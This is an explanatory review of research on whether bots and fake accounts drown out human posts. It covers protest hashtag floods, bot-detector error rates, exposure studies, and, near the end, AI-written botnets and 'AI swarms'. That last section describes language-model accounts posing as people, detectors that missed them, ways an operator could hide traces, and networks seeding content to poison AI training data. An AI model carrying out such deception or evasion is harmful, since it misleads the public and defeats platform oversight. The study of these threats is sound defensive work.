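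Twitter's search had two modes at the time. Real-time search showed the newest tweets first. Relevance search, the default, also factored in a tweet's popularity and its author's connections to the person searching. People made 233,000 real-time searches for the attacked hashtags and 1.1 million relevance searches. The relevance results contained 53% fewer bot tweets than the real-time results, and the top five contained 64% fewer.

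Thomas and colleagues report how much relevance ranking reduced spam in search results, but not the share of spam in each kind of search. If bots posted a third of the tweets in real-time results, as they did of all tweets, then about five of the 15 tweets in a typical search came from bots. Relevance ranking would have cut that to two or three, since it still let through almost half of the spam. Most people used this ranking by default.

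This study comes closer to measuring exposure than any other hashtag study here, because it counts the results Twitter returned to people. It doesn't show how many of those results anyone read, or whether the attack led protesters to tweet less.

### A botnet in Syria

The flood in Syria was slower and lasted much longer. While collecting tweets about the civil war, Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016, *Dissecting a Social Botnet*) noticed a cluster of accounts that kept retweeting each other. They traced the retweets back and identified 130 accounts, active over 35 weeks in 2012. One account wrote a new tweet about every four minutes, and many of the others retweeted it. About 15 of the 130 may have belonged to real people who retweeted the bots without knowing they were bots.

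The team sorted 1,022 of the botnet's tweets by subject and compared them with tweets by ordinary users. Just over half of the botnet's tweets were news, often from sites linked to the Syrian state news agency. Another 32% had nothing to do with the war, compared with 3% of tweets by ordinary Arabic-speaking users. Some of these reported routine domestic news, such as 13,500 government jobs for young people, a tactic the researchers call smoke screening. Others added #Syria to foreign stories, such as a sexual abuse scandal at the BBC, a tactic they call misdirecting.

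In its busiest week, the botnet had 64 core accounts, which posted a median of 5,733 tweets each. That suggests roughly 52,000 tweets a day, when the researchers were collecting between 150,000 and 500,000 a day about Syria. The botnet may have supplied between about a tenth and a third of the stream that week, though much less for most of the time it was active.

People mostly ignored the botnet. Abokhodair and colleagues listed the 100 most retweeted tweets of each week, and the botnet took 181 of the 3,500 places, or about 5%. Only 15 of those 181 tweets had any retweets from accounts that seemed to belong to people. One tweet reached fourth place with 1,041 retweets, all from the botnet. Another, which linked to a political cartoon, had 237 retweets from people and 1,043 from bots. The researchers compiled these rankings themselves, so a bot tweet in fourth place didn't displace other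 tweets from a list that Twitter users saw.

Retweet counts don't measure how many people searched for #Syria and gave up. Twitter suspended the botnet in November 2012, and many of its busiest accounts went silent at the same time. Such a sudden removal is a good way to test whether bots crowd out real speech, but the influence analysis counts only what the botnet got into the top 100.

### Bots on both sides in Mexico

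In 2014, 43 students disappeared in Mexico. The attorney general cut off reporters' questions about the case by saying "ya me cansé" ("I'm tired"), and protesters turned the phrase into the hashtag #YaMeCanse. According to Motherboard's *Mexico's Troll Bots Are Threatening the Lives of Activists*, it became the most used hashtag in the country's history, and bots attacked it immediately. For *On the influence of social bots in online protests*, Suárez-Serrato and colleagues (2016) ran the accounts that used the hashtag through BotOrNot, a program that estimates whether an account is automated. They concluded that bots had played "a critical role in disrupting online communication" about the protests, but described the analysis as preliminary.

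Remezcla's *Was the #YaMeCansé Hashtag Hijacked By EPN Twitter Bots?* reports that the hashtag trended in Mexico for 26 days in a row, with more than 4 million mentions, before vanishing from the list of trending topics. A Mexican website blamed bots that supported the president. But extra tweets should raise a hashtag's count, so bots would explain the disappearance only if something else also happened, such as Twitter demoting the hashtag because it was full of spam. Newer topics may also have overtaken it. The number of mentions doesn't show how much people would have posted without the bots.

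Other bots in Mexico helped activists. Velázquez, Yazdani and Suárez-Serrato (2018), in *Socialbots supporting human rights*, studied the Twitter discussion of a report on human rights abuses at Tanhuato and found that bots helped spread information about it among human users. The researchers also had to adapt BotOrNot for tweets in Spanish, which is a reason for caution about the earlier result. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) reviews work of this kind and describes both the #YaMeCanse finding and an experiment in which bots had very little effect on a conversation network.

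### Who turns up when the opposition speaks

If someone uses bots to suppress dissent, the bots should be more active when there is more dissent. Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022), in *Why Botter*, tested this with pro-government bots on Russian Twitter. The bots reacted to opposition activity, and more strongly to online activity than to street protests. This is consistent with an operator who cares mainly about the online conversation.

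The result is evidence about the bots' purpose but doesn't establish whether they succeeded. Opposition posts would also have competed with each other, as in the election-night example.

A government can distract the public with posts written by people instead of bots. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that people pretending to be ordinary citizens write 448 million posts a year for the Chinese government, or about 1.2 million a day. If the government hires as many as 2 million people for this work, as observers had suspected, each would need to write only about four posts a week.

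According to Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*, the researchers found that the posts avoided controversy and arguments with critics, and instead changed the subject and praised China, the Communist Party and its revolutionary history. Before this, many academics and journalists had assumed that the writers argued for the government's side. Powell (2016), in *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds*, adds that the posts were meant to look like topics going viral. The Syrian botnet used job announcements in a similar way, but people wrote the Chinese posts.

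The 448 million is again a count of posts, not of the readers they reached or the criticism they displaced.

King and colleagues also found that readers were poor at spotting the programme's posts. Most posts that users publicly accused of being government work argued for the government's side, unlike the real ones. Five years later, people faced a similar problem with spam on Twitter.

### Chinese city names in November 2022

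On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people. Many blamed COVID restrictions for trapping the victims, and protests spread to other cities. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of those cities found page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* reported one analysis which found that suspected spam accounts at one point posted more than 95% of the latest results for "Beijing".

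The spam looked deliberate. The broadcaster Michigan Public (2022) noted that the Chinese government was known to use irrelevant spam in this way. The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* (2022) reported that accounts silent for months or years had become active again that Sunday. Recorded Future, an American cybersecurity company, judged that the government was probably behind the spam, according to a Guardian article quoted by Pam (2022) in *China accused of flooding social media with spam to crowd out protest*.

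In Stanford's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, David Thiel argues that much of the surge was an illusion. Platforms take days to find and delete spam, so a search for recent posts returns most of the spam from today and little of the spam from last week. Suppose spammers post 10,000 tweets every day and Twitter deletes half of what remains each day. A researcher who searches on Sunday night finds 10,000 spam tweets from Sunday, 5,000 from Saturday and only about 160 from Monday. A steady flow then looks like a 64-fold increase over the week.

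To check, Thiel's team searched for the names of 39 Chinese cities at several different times:

| Search began | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 21–29 November | Peaks on 27 and 28 November, mostly spam |
| 30 November | 15–30 November | Plenty of spam before the fire, a lull just before the protests, and a much smaller peak on 28 November |
| 4 December | 29 November–4 December | A peak in the last two days, higher than any in November |
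| 8 December | 23–28 November | The peak on 28 November cut almost in half, the one on 27 November slightly lower |

The shrinking peak is less persuasive than the other two results, because Twitter would also have deleted a deliberate flood. Those two results show that the spam was already common before there were protests to hide, and that it was heavier in early December, when the protests had largely ended.

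Reporting supported the same conclusion. Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese "sex bots" may just be sex bots* (2022) found similar advertisements in Chinese-language searches for Berlin and London. When Semafor wrote to a contact listed on many of the escort accounts, somebody replied and asked where in Beijing the client was. Alex Stamos, the director of the observatory where Thiel worked, at first thought the spam looked like an intentional attack. By the end of that week, he thought Twitter's ability to fight non-English spam might be collapsing. The company had recently lost much of its staff.

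Two of the arguments against a deliberate flood are weaker. Thiel suggests that a government would have targeted protest hashtags rather than city names, but someone looking for news of a protest in Shanghai would naturally search for "Shanghai". Real advertisements also don't rule out a state operation, because a government could buy or hire accounts that had been used for commercial spam. *Twitter's Hong Kong Archives* (2019), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that some of the bots used against the 2019 Hong Kong protests had earlier posted such spam.

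Ordinary spam and poor moderation still seem the better explanation for 2022. To settle the question, someone would have had to collect the tweets as they appeared, over a long period and with search terms chosen in advance. Thiel knew of no analysis based on such a collection.

Thiel accepts that the spam drowned out protest content in searches, whatever the motive behind it. It appeared under "Top" as well as "Latest", so relevance ranking protected people less than it should have. Its reach outside search was probably small, since most of the hundreds of accounts Semafor looked at had no followers.

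Protesters also kept posting. Retweeted posts about the cities were mostly genuine and peaked on 27 November. Thiel's team found 48,603 tweets with common protest hashtags and slogans between 22 November and 1 December, with the most on 29 November. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* reports that Wang Zhi'an, a former Chinese state television journalist, noticed the same slogans had appeared in several cities almost at once. He argued that this could only have happened because protesters shared information on Chinese-language Twitter. If he is right, a good deal of protest news got through despite the spam, though nobody measured how many people searched for it and missed it.

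### The same searches since 2022

The spam continued after the protests. On 13 May 2024, when Australian television reported on a Chinese spy in the country, people who searched X for "Australia" in Chinese mostly found advertisements for sports betting, according to DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024). The advertisers used the names of places with popular teams, and the links led to gambling sites that seemed to work. DFRLab counted more than a thousand bot accounts in searches that month. Nearly all of them must have been recent, since all the active spambots it examined dated from April.

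DFRLab concluded that the spam, including that of 2022, was commercial and suppressed political posts by coincidence. No account advertised both gambling and escorts, which suggests several separate operators. DFRLab also thinks that operators leave new accounts idle to make them look less suspicious. That would explain why dormant accounts suddenly start posting, even if no government is involved.

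X now takes the opposite view. Early in 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that China floods search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest", using a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts. X may well have records that outsiders lack, but The Strategist notes that the company released no data and didn't explain how it reached the number. Domino Theory's *X Says China Floods Site With Porn to Drown Out Unrest* adds that known Chinese state networks usually post the Communist Party's messages, not advertisements for sex.

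Since the spam also fills searches in quiet periods, finding it during unrest proves little. X would need to show that the spam increases more than other posting does during unrest, and that it increases less in searches for places like Berlin. X could do this with its own logs, including copies of posts it has since deleted.

Later in 2026, X also blamed Chinese bots for some of the opposition to data centres in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a researcher at Clemson University checked the accounts and found that most had no engagement. People can see a post without responding to it, so this doesn't prove that nobody saw the posts, but it makes a large effect on public opinion hard to believe. Checking such claims may become harder. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) used the episode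 to argue that the United States has dismantled much of its capacity to study foreign influence campaigns.

### Do people stop speaking?

Flooding could also silence people by making a platform so unpleasant that they leave. The evidence comes mainly from interviews. In 2023 X began ranking paying accounts' replies above others, and spambots paid to appear at the top of the replies to popular Chinese-language posts. Three well-known political bloggers told Voice of America that this had made people less willing to join in, according to DFRLab. The Strategist also cites reporting from that year that spam and sextortion had driven some Chinese-language users off the platform. Neither source includes an estimate of how many people left or stopped taking part, and sextortion may frighten people away for reasons unrelated to crowded replies.

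Research on activists has more often found that bots change their mood and relationships than that bots silence them. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) found that bots made activists' sentiment more negative but did not reduce their engagement. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied relationships using retweets from the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. They examined the accounts at the core of the retweet network on 7 and 8 June, at the height of the protests, and the same accounts again on 1 and 2 September. Between 42% and 55% of the core accounts seemed to be bots, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold, and only 12% of interactions at the peak were between two humans.

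For each of 3,291 people, the researchers measured how many of their human contacts were connected to each other. Those connections had weakened more by September if the contacts had more links to bots in June. Closely connected groups of activists showed the same pattern, and the weakening was concentrated among supporters of the movement.

Li and colleagues found only an association between bots and the weakening of ties within a movement, though they suggest that bots cause it. Bots may gather around the fastest-spreading posts, which also attract people who join in for two days and then lose interest. The ties between those people would have weakened anyway. The researchers used each person's network from before the peak as a baseline, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

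By September, people were retweeting far less about Black Lives Matter. About 60% of the humans in the core were still retweeting something, but only 5% were retweeting about the movement. The suspected bots also retweeted less about it, with 69% still active but only 12% still on the topic. We would expect a steep decline three months after a protest peak, with or without bots.

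## How much attention do automated accounts get?

Outside hashtag searches, bots need followers or reshares to be seen. The best-known studies of their reach in feeds use data from 2006 to early 2021, mostly from Twitter. That was before Twitter became X in 2023 and before operators could have language models write their posts, so the findings are best read as historical.

### 6% of accounts, 31% of tweets

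For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected every public tweet linking to articles from 120 websites that news organisations and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. They gathered 13.6 million tweets with links to 389,569 articles between May 2016 and March 2017, a period that included the US presidential election. In two samples of 50 articles, they could verify fewer than 15%.

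To find bots, they used their own lab's program Botometer, formerly called BotOrNot. It scores an account between 0 and 1 using more than a thousand features, such as when the account tweets and whom it interacts with. They counted accounts that scored above 0.5 as likely bots. They drew 1,000 accounts at random from those that had shared at least one of the articles, and could score 915 of them.

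| | Total | From likely bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 915 | 54 | 6% |
| Tweets linking to low-credibility articles | 11,656 | 3,587 | 31% |
| Different low-credibility articles | 7,726 | 2,608 | 34% |
| Tweets linking to fact-checks | 598 | 4 | 0.7% |

Likely bots posted an average of 66 links to these sites, compared with about nine for other accounts. The sample had only 54 likely bots, so a few unusually active ones could change the 31% figure considerably. Shao and colleagues also scored 961 of the most active accounts in the full data and classed 33% as bots, so even in this group most were probably people.

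All of these figures count posts rather than views. Some accounts tweeted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, presumably to much the same followers. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation*, a German collection of reactions to the study, said that researchers receive tweets unfiltered, so their data may include bot-amplified tweets that Twitter later made less visible.

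Retweets are better evidence of attention, because somebody has to see a tweet before passing it on. People retweeted articles posted by likely bots as much as articles posted by other people. Shao and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell bots from humans, though people may not have cared who posted a story they liked.

Bots were also common among the accounts that tweeted an article within seconds of its first appearance, which Shao and colleagues suggest helped it go viral. But they looked for this pattern only in the 1,000 most viral stories. Most articles went almost unnoticed, and a bot that tweets every new article from a site would be among the first to tweet those too. To show that early bots help articles spread, we would need to compare the viral articles with the ones that went unnoticed.

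Lou and colleagues compared their model with the most quoted evidence of influence in the study by Shao and colleagues, that human tweets about an article grew faster than bot tweets. If one article gets 10 tweets from bots and 30 from people, and a more popular one gets 100 and 500, the number of human tweets per bot tweet rises from three to five. This looks like amplification, but the bots' share of all tweets falls from 25% to 17%. Shao and colleagues did find that bots posted a smaller share of the tweets about more popular articles, so bots may have been joining in with stories that were already popular.

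Shao and colleagues also simulated disconnecting accounts one by one from the retweet network of 630,368 accounts. Disconnecting the most retweeted accounts, few of which were likely bots, reduced the spread of these articles the most. Disconnecting the accounts with the highest bot scores was the next best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. The simulation assumes that nobody else would have posted an article once its usual promoters were gone.

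### False news without the bots

*The spread of true and false news online* (2018) seems to contradict this conclusion. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 retweet chains, involving some 3 million people, for stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after allowing for the posting account's age, activity and number of followers.

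Vosoughi and colleagues removed every account that a detector labelled a bot before comparing how true and false news spread. When they put the bots back, both kinds of news spread faster, by about the same amount, and false news still spread faster than true news. The result held when they used a second detector, and when they removed every retweet chain that a bot had started, including the human retweets in it. They conclude that false news spreads faster because people are more likely to share it.

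That explains the gap between false and true news, but not how much bots add to either. Suppose people retweet a true story 1,000 times and a false one 1,700 times, and bots add 30% to each. Bots then produce 23% of all the retweets, but the false story still gets 1.7 times as many as the true one. Both papers could therefore be right.

Shao and colleagues replied that Vosoughi's team had studied only the small subset of stories that somebody had fact-checked, and had overlooked bots that reshare links posted by people, an objection that Truong and colleagues later repeated. The second point seems too strong, since Vosoughi's team did remove all the accounts they had identified as bots. But removing those accounts leaves in the data any retweets by people who saw a story because a bot had shared it. Twitter's public records link each retweet to the original tweet, so they don't show whose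 copy a person saw.

Both teams also relied on Botometer or its predecessor, although Vosoughi's team checked the result with another program. A detector can miss bots, which leaves some of their activity in the "human" data, or mislabel people as bots, which removes human activity from it.

### How a good detector can overcount

If 20 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people will flag 67 accounts: 18 bots and 49 people. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be people, and a researcher who trusted the detector would report that 6.7% of the accounts are bots when the true figure is 2%.

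The same detector does much better where bots are common:

| True number of bots in 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Total flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 475 | 95% |

When bots are rare, there are so many people to misjudge that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than there are bots. If we know the detector's error rates, we can correct for them:

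true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here *d* is the fraction of bots the detector catches and *f* is the fraction of people it wrongly flags. If *d* were 90%, the 54 accounts Botometer flagged in Shao and colleagues' sample would imply about 50 bots in the sample with *f* at 1%, but only about ten with *f* at 5%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that a small change in *f* can greatly change the estimate.

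Botometer's published figure of 94% is the area under the ROC curve, which means that if we pick one known bot and one known human at random, the program gives the bot the higher score 94% of the time. We can't work out the false-positive rate from this figure alone, because that rate also depends on where researchers set the threshold. The figure may also overstate how well Botometer classifies people arguing about an election, because the test accounts came from the same collections as the accounts it was trained on and may have been easier to classify.

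Shao and colleagues adjusted the scores so that readers could treat them as levels of confidence that an account is a bot. The adjustment depends on the mix of accounts used to make it. If half of those accounts were bots, a score of 0.5 would mean a 50% chance that an account is a bot. In a population where only 5% are bots, the same score would mean a chance of about 5%, and a score of 0.9 about 32%.

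The developers have a reasonable defence. They describe 0.5 as a cautious threshold and report that other thresholds lead to the same conclusions. They also found that the program doesn't simply give high scores to busy accounts. Their fact-check figures also support this defence. Likely bots posted 31% of the links to unreliable sites but only 0.7% of the links to fact-checks, whereas a random selection of mislabelled people would have shared fact-checks about as often as everyone else.

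The people mislabelled as bots might not be a random sample, though. Someone who posts partisan links all day may look automated and have no interest in fact-checks. Shao and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between bots and people, because many accounts mix automated and human activity. The expert quoted by the Science Media Center was sceptical of focusing on bot identification at all, and belonged to a group that had criticised these methods several times.

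Errors could also make the count too low. Of the 1,000 accounts in the original sample, 85 had been suspended, deleted or made private before Botometer could score them. Suspended accounts are more likely than most to be bots. If all 85 were bots, the total would rise to 139, or about 14%.

### People who post like bots

Some people do post on that scale. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters with Twitter accounts during the 2020 election. About 0.3% of them, or 2,107 people, shared 80% of the group's fake news. These "supersharers" didn't seem to use automation. They tended to be older than the rest of the group and were more likely to be women and Republicans.

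Sharing of ordinary political news was less concentrated. Baribi-Bartov's team found that 11,199 people accounted for 80% of it, more than five times as many as for fake news.

The supersharers' posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on Twitter, so they had a real audience. But the study can't show how much bots added, because it sampled only accounts that the researchers could match to a voter. It does establish that when a tiny group of accounts produces most of the bad links, those accounts aren't necessarily automated.

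### Bots and verified accounts during protests

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, compared the attention different kinds of accounts received during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and the 2018 Yellow Vest protests in France. They collected nearly all the tweets with relevant hashtags, from about 630,000 and 880,000 users respectively, and ran their own bot detector on the accounts.

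The detector classed about 40% of accounts as bots, far more than the 6% in Shao and colleagues' sample. If its error rates match those in the table above, about 41% of the accounts really were bots. The true share would fall below 20% only if the detector wrongly flagged roughly 30% or more of human accounts. That is possible, since the researchers warn that such programs may perform worse on unfamiliar data.

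González-Bailón and De Domenico's detector also flagged several thousand accounts that Twitter had verified, belonging to news organisations, journalists and public figures. The researchers put these in a separate "media" category, which made up less than 1% of users. They therefore compared bots with verified accounts that the detector had rated as similarly bot-like.

Verified accounts received far more retweets per account than unverified bots or ordinary people. Unverified bots received slightly more than ordinary people, even after the researchers adjusted for follower counts. But there were so few verified accounts that they received only a small fraction of all retweets, and bots interacted with more people in total. The description "less central" therefore fits a typical bot but not bots as a group.

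The researchers also asked whether bots had lifted obscure news outlets to prominence. They used data on visits to news sites to find outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web. More bots retweeted these outlets, but more people did too. The link disappeared when the researchers counted bots as a fraction of all retweeting accounts.

### What reached people's feeds

Retweet counts leave out people who saw a post but didn't retweet it. A few studies have come closer to counting every exposure, but they cover inauthentic accounts, which people may have run by hand.

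For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election and collected the tweets that reached their timelines. They looked for tweets from accounts that impersonated Americans and were run by the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. In the last month of the campaign, an average of about four of these tweets reached each user per day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

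Even four a day is misleading as a description of a typical user. Over the whole campaign, 1% of the respondents received 70% of the Russian tweets, and 10% received 98%. If the last month followed the same pattern, the tweets were distributed roughly like this:

| Respondents | Share of Russian tweets | Tweets per person |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 280 a day |
| Next 9% | 28% | 12 a day |
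| Remaining 90% | 2% | One every 11 days |

For most people, losing one place in a feed every 11 days is hardly crowding out. It could have been severe for the 15 people with the most Russian tweets in their timelines, but they probably followed a great many accounts, and we would need to know how many other tweets they received to judge. Eady and colleagues also counted tweets that people could have seen, whether or not they scrolled to them.

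By election day, between 75% and 80% of these exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. The operation depended heavily on real people to spread its posts, much as inauthentic accounts do in the SimSoM model.

Meta's own records show what appeared on Facebook users' screens. Appel, Kim and colleagues used them in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), a joint project between Meta and outside researchers. They studied 49 networks that Meta had removed for hiding who ran them. Thirteen were in Meta's category for sophisticated efforts to manipulate public debate, and 36 used politics to make money. The data cover June 2020 to February 2021.

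The networks reached about 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15% of active users. But among the participants who saw any of the networks' content in the 41 days before the election, that content made up an average of 0.3% of the political posts they viewed, and only 3% at the 99th percentile. Less than 10% of what people saw on Facebook was political, so if these participants were typical, the networks supplied fewer than about three in every 10,000 posts they saw.

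Very little of this reach came from the volume of posts. The 49 networks published 81,729 posts on Facebook in nearly eight months, or about 350 a day. The Syrian botnet on Twitter posted at about 150 times that rate in its busiest week, but people mostly ignored its posts. Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, largely because unconnected users reshared their posts. One group in Kosovo used a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts, and other people reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times.

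These numbers give a rough upper limit on how much political content the networks' posts directly displaced. If every view of those posts replaced a view of another political post, the exposed participants lost an average of three political posts in 1,000. This limit excludes indirect losses, such as those from fake likes that lift someone else's post or from people leaving the platform. It also excludes any networks that Meta failed to catch or whose data it hadn't kept.

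### How 126 million becomes 0.004%

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, review studies of this kind and argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see. In their clearest example, Facebook said that posts from the Internet Research Agency may have reached 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but estimated that those posts were only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds, or one post in 25,000. At that rate, someone who saw 200 posts a day would have come across one about every four months.

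Budak and colleagues also warn against treating shares as a measure of what people see. They cite an American study of web links in which fake news sites received 7.0% of the clicks on links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times on Facebook, but only 2.5% in representative data. Counting only the widely shared links therefore made fake news look nearly three times as popular as it was. The same problem could affect Shao and colleagues' count of tweets, though not necessarily to the same degree.

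The 31% covers only links to unreliable sites. According to another study that Budak and colleagues cite, such sites supplied 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter during the 2016 campaign. If bots had posted 31% of those links, they would have supplied about 2% of all the political links people saw. This is only a rough estimate, because the studies used different lists of sites and bots may have had smaller audiences than people.

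The review by Budak and colleagues covers misinformation from any source, not just automated accounts, and most of its evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. They expect feeds elsewhere to contain more false content, partly because platforms spend less on moderation there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and dealing with misleading posts went to countries outside the United States. The hashtag floods in Syria, Russia and Mexico happened in countries where researchers have weaker data on what people see.

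Averages over a whole platform could also hide a flood of bot posts on one topic, such as a protest hashtag. Low average exposure is good evidence that bots didn't fill most people's feeds in 2016 or 2020, but much weaker evidence about what people found when they searched for a particular event.

### Losing an audience and changing a mind

Eady and colleagues also asked whether the Russian tweets had changed anyone's views. They compared each respondent's answers in April 2016 with their answers just before the election and with how they said they had voted. Receiving more of the tweets wasn't meaningfully associated with changes in people's policy positions or in how far apart they thought the candidates were.

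The study's best estimate was that the tweets reduced Trump's support by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The interval includes zero, and its upper end is about the size of Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, though Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the tweets as Democrats or independents, so the people most exposed were likely to vote for Trump anyway. Eady and colleagues stress that an observational study can't firmly establish cause. They also note that a campaign may do its damage indirectly, through the public reaction to it.

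This result is little evidence about whether bots crowd out other posts, though people often cite it as proof that bots don't matter. The gibberish that bots posted under Russian protest hashtags in 2011 contained no argument, but it still took up places in search results. A post can also persuade without displacing much, since a single false story could change a reader's mind while taking up one place in a feed of hundreds.

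The person harmed may also be someone other than the reader. When an automated post takes the place of a protester's report, the reader's opinions may stay the same, perhaps because she read similar news elsewhere, but the protester has still lost a reader. A survey of readers' opinions can't detect that loss, however many people it includes.

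## What has generative AI changed about bot floods?

Until about 2022, bots could post in bulk but couldn't write well. Bots on Russian election hashtags posted gibberish, and those behind Turkey's fake trends tweeted random dictionary words. Anyone who wanted posts that sounded human had to employ people, as the Chinese government did for its estimated 448 million posts a year. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the older bots as repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators as more plausible but slow and expensive. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent and varied text at very little cost, so whoever runs the accounts no longer has to choose between volume and plausibility.

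The variety of AI-generated text probably matters more for flooding than its fluency. Copies of one post share a single place in a SimSoM feed, and X ranks similar posts lower. A language model can reword one message a thousand times or write about a thousand subjects. A filter that compares meanings could still catch the rewordings, but it would have no basis for linking the posts on unrelated subjects.

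Repetition also made bots easier to catch. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour too similar to be independent. Suppose one account in 100 shares a given link on a given day. If accounts chose links independently, the chance of one sharing a particular set of five would be one in ten billion, so a hundred accounts that share all five probably have something in common. The connection may be innocent, since members of the same movement share links too. The same reasoning applies to identical sentences, but a language model can give every account its own wording, though this doesn't hide shared links or accounts that all follow each other.

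### A botnet with ChatGPT

An early AI-powered botnet on Twitter still left traces in its wording and its links. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found 9,112 accounts that had tweeted it between October 2022 and April 2023. When they checked 100 by hand, about three-quarters seemed to belong to people who were quoting or retweeting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious news sites. Those links led the researchers to 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

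The fox8 accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. About 36% of their tweets were replies. They were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as accounts in a comparison group were, although every account in that group had tweeted the same ChatGPT phrase.

Fox8 was hardly a flood. Its accounts had posted about 150 tweets each, or 170,000 in total. At the rate of its busiest week, the Syrian botnet would have posted that many in little more than three days. Fox8 accounts had 74 followers on average, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts. Even if the other 60 were all real people, that is a small following on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. In SimSoM, an inauthentic account has about 100 real followers at the lower infiltration setting, in a network of only 10,000 people. Yang and Menczer had no data on how many people saw the tweets.

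Programs that examined the accounts one at a time did badly. Botometer, which earlier studies had relied on, recognised almost none of them; the version tested was trained before ChatGPT came out. A classifier from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, did fairly well on a test set that was half bots and half people. When Yang and Menczer then tried it on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some people had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

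The shared links and the dense network of follows were much better clues, but the researchers knew where to look only because the operator had failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. A more careful operator could have found and deleted those tweets with a keyword search. Fox8 may not show how well AI-run accounts do in general, because the careless ones are the easiest to find.

### The argument about AI swarms

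In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues, including Menczer, argue that much more capable networks are coming, which they call malicious AI swarms. A swarm consists of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal while varying what they say. They adapt to how people respond, operate on several platforms and need little human supervision.

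The harm they emphasise most is false consensus. If many seemingly unrelated people in a community express the same view, others may conclude that most people hold it and adjust their own. This needs far fewer posts than crowding people out of a feed, because the accounts have to be noticed but don't have to fill the page. The article also covers harassment, the corruption of AI training data and the drowning out of human conversation. Its evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others:

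| Subject | What the article documents | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies | Swarms test millions of messages and spread the ones that work |
| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Swarms create an illusion of majority agreement |
| AI training data | A pro-Kremlin network copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, apparently for AI crawlers | Models absorb the false stories when companies retrain them |
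| Feeds | No measured case | AI-written spam overwhelms feeds and makes human conversation harder to find |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and point out that platforms would have a commercial reason to step in if users started leaving. Nine months later, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people to keep directing such campaigns at first, using AI to translate content and produce more of it.

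Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a similar picture from inside a platform. AI-generated content had become nearly standard in many of the threats the company tracks, but Meta had not seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. Meta thinks its defences still hold these operations back because they rely more on behaviour and technical signals than on how convincing a post is, but it expects this advantage to be temporary. Neither assessment can rule out undetected swarms, which matters because the main worry is that swarms will pass for people.

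### Can AI accounts win followers?

In the Indiana models, bots do more harm by infiltration, which means winning real followers, than by repeating posts. Bots in a swarm have an advantage at infiltration because they can hold a conversation. They can answer a question, remember the answer a week later and join in with a community's jokes. An operator with a language model could run thousands of these conversations, far more than a person could keep up by hand.

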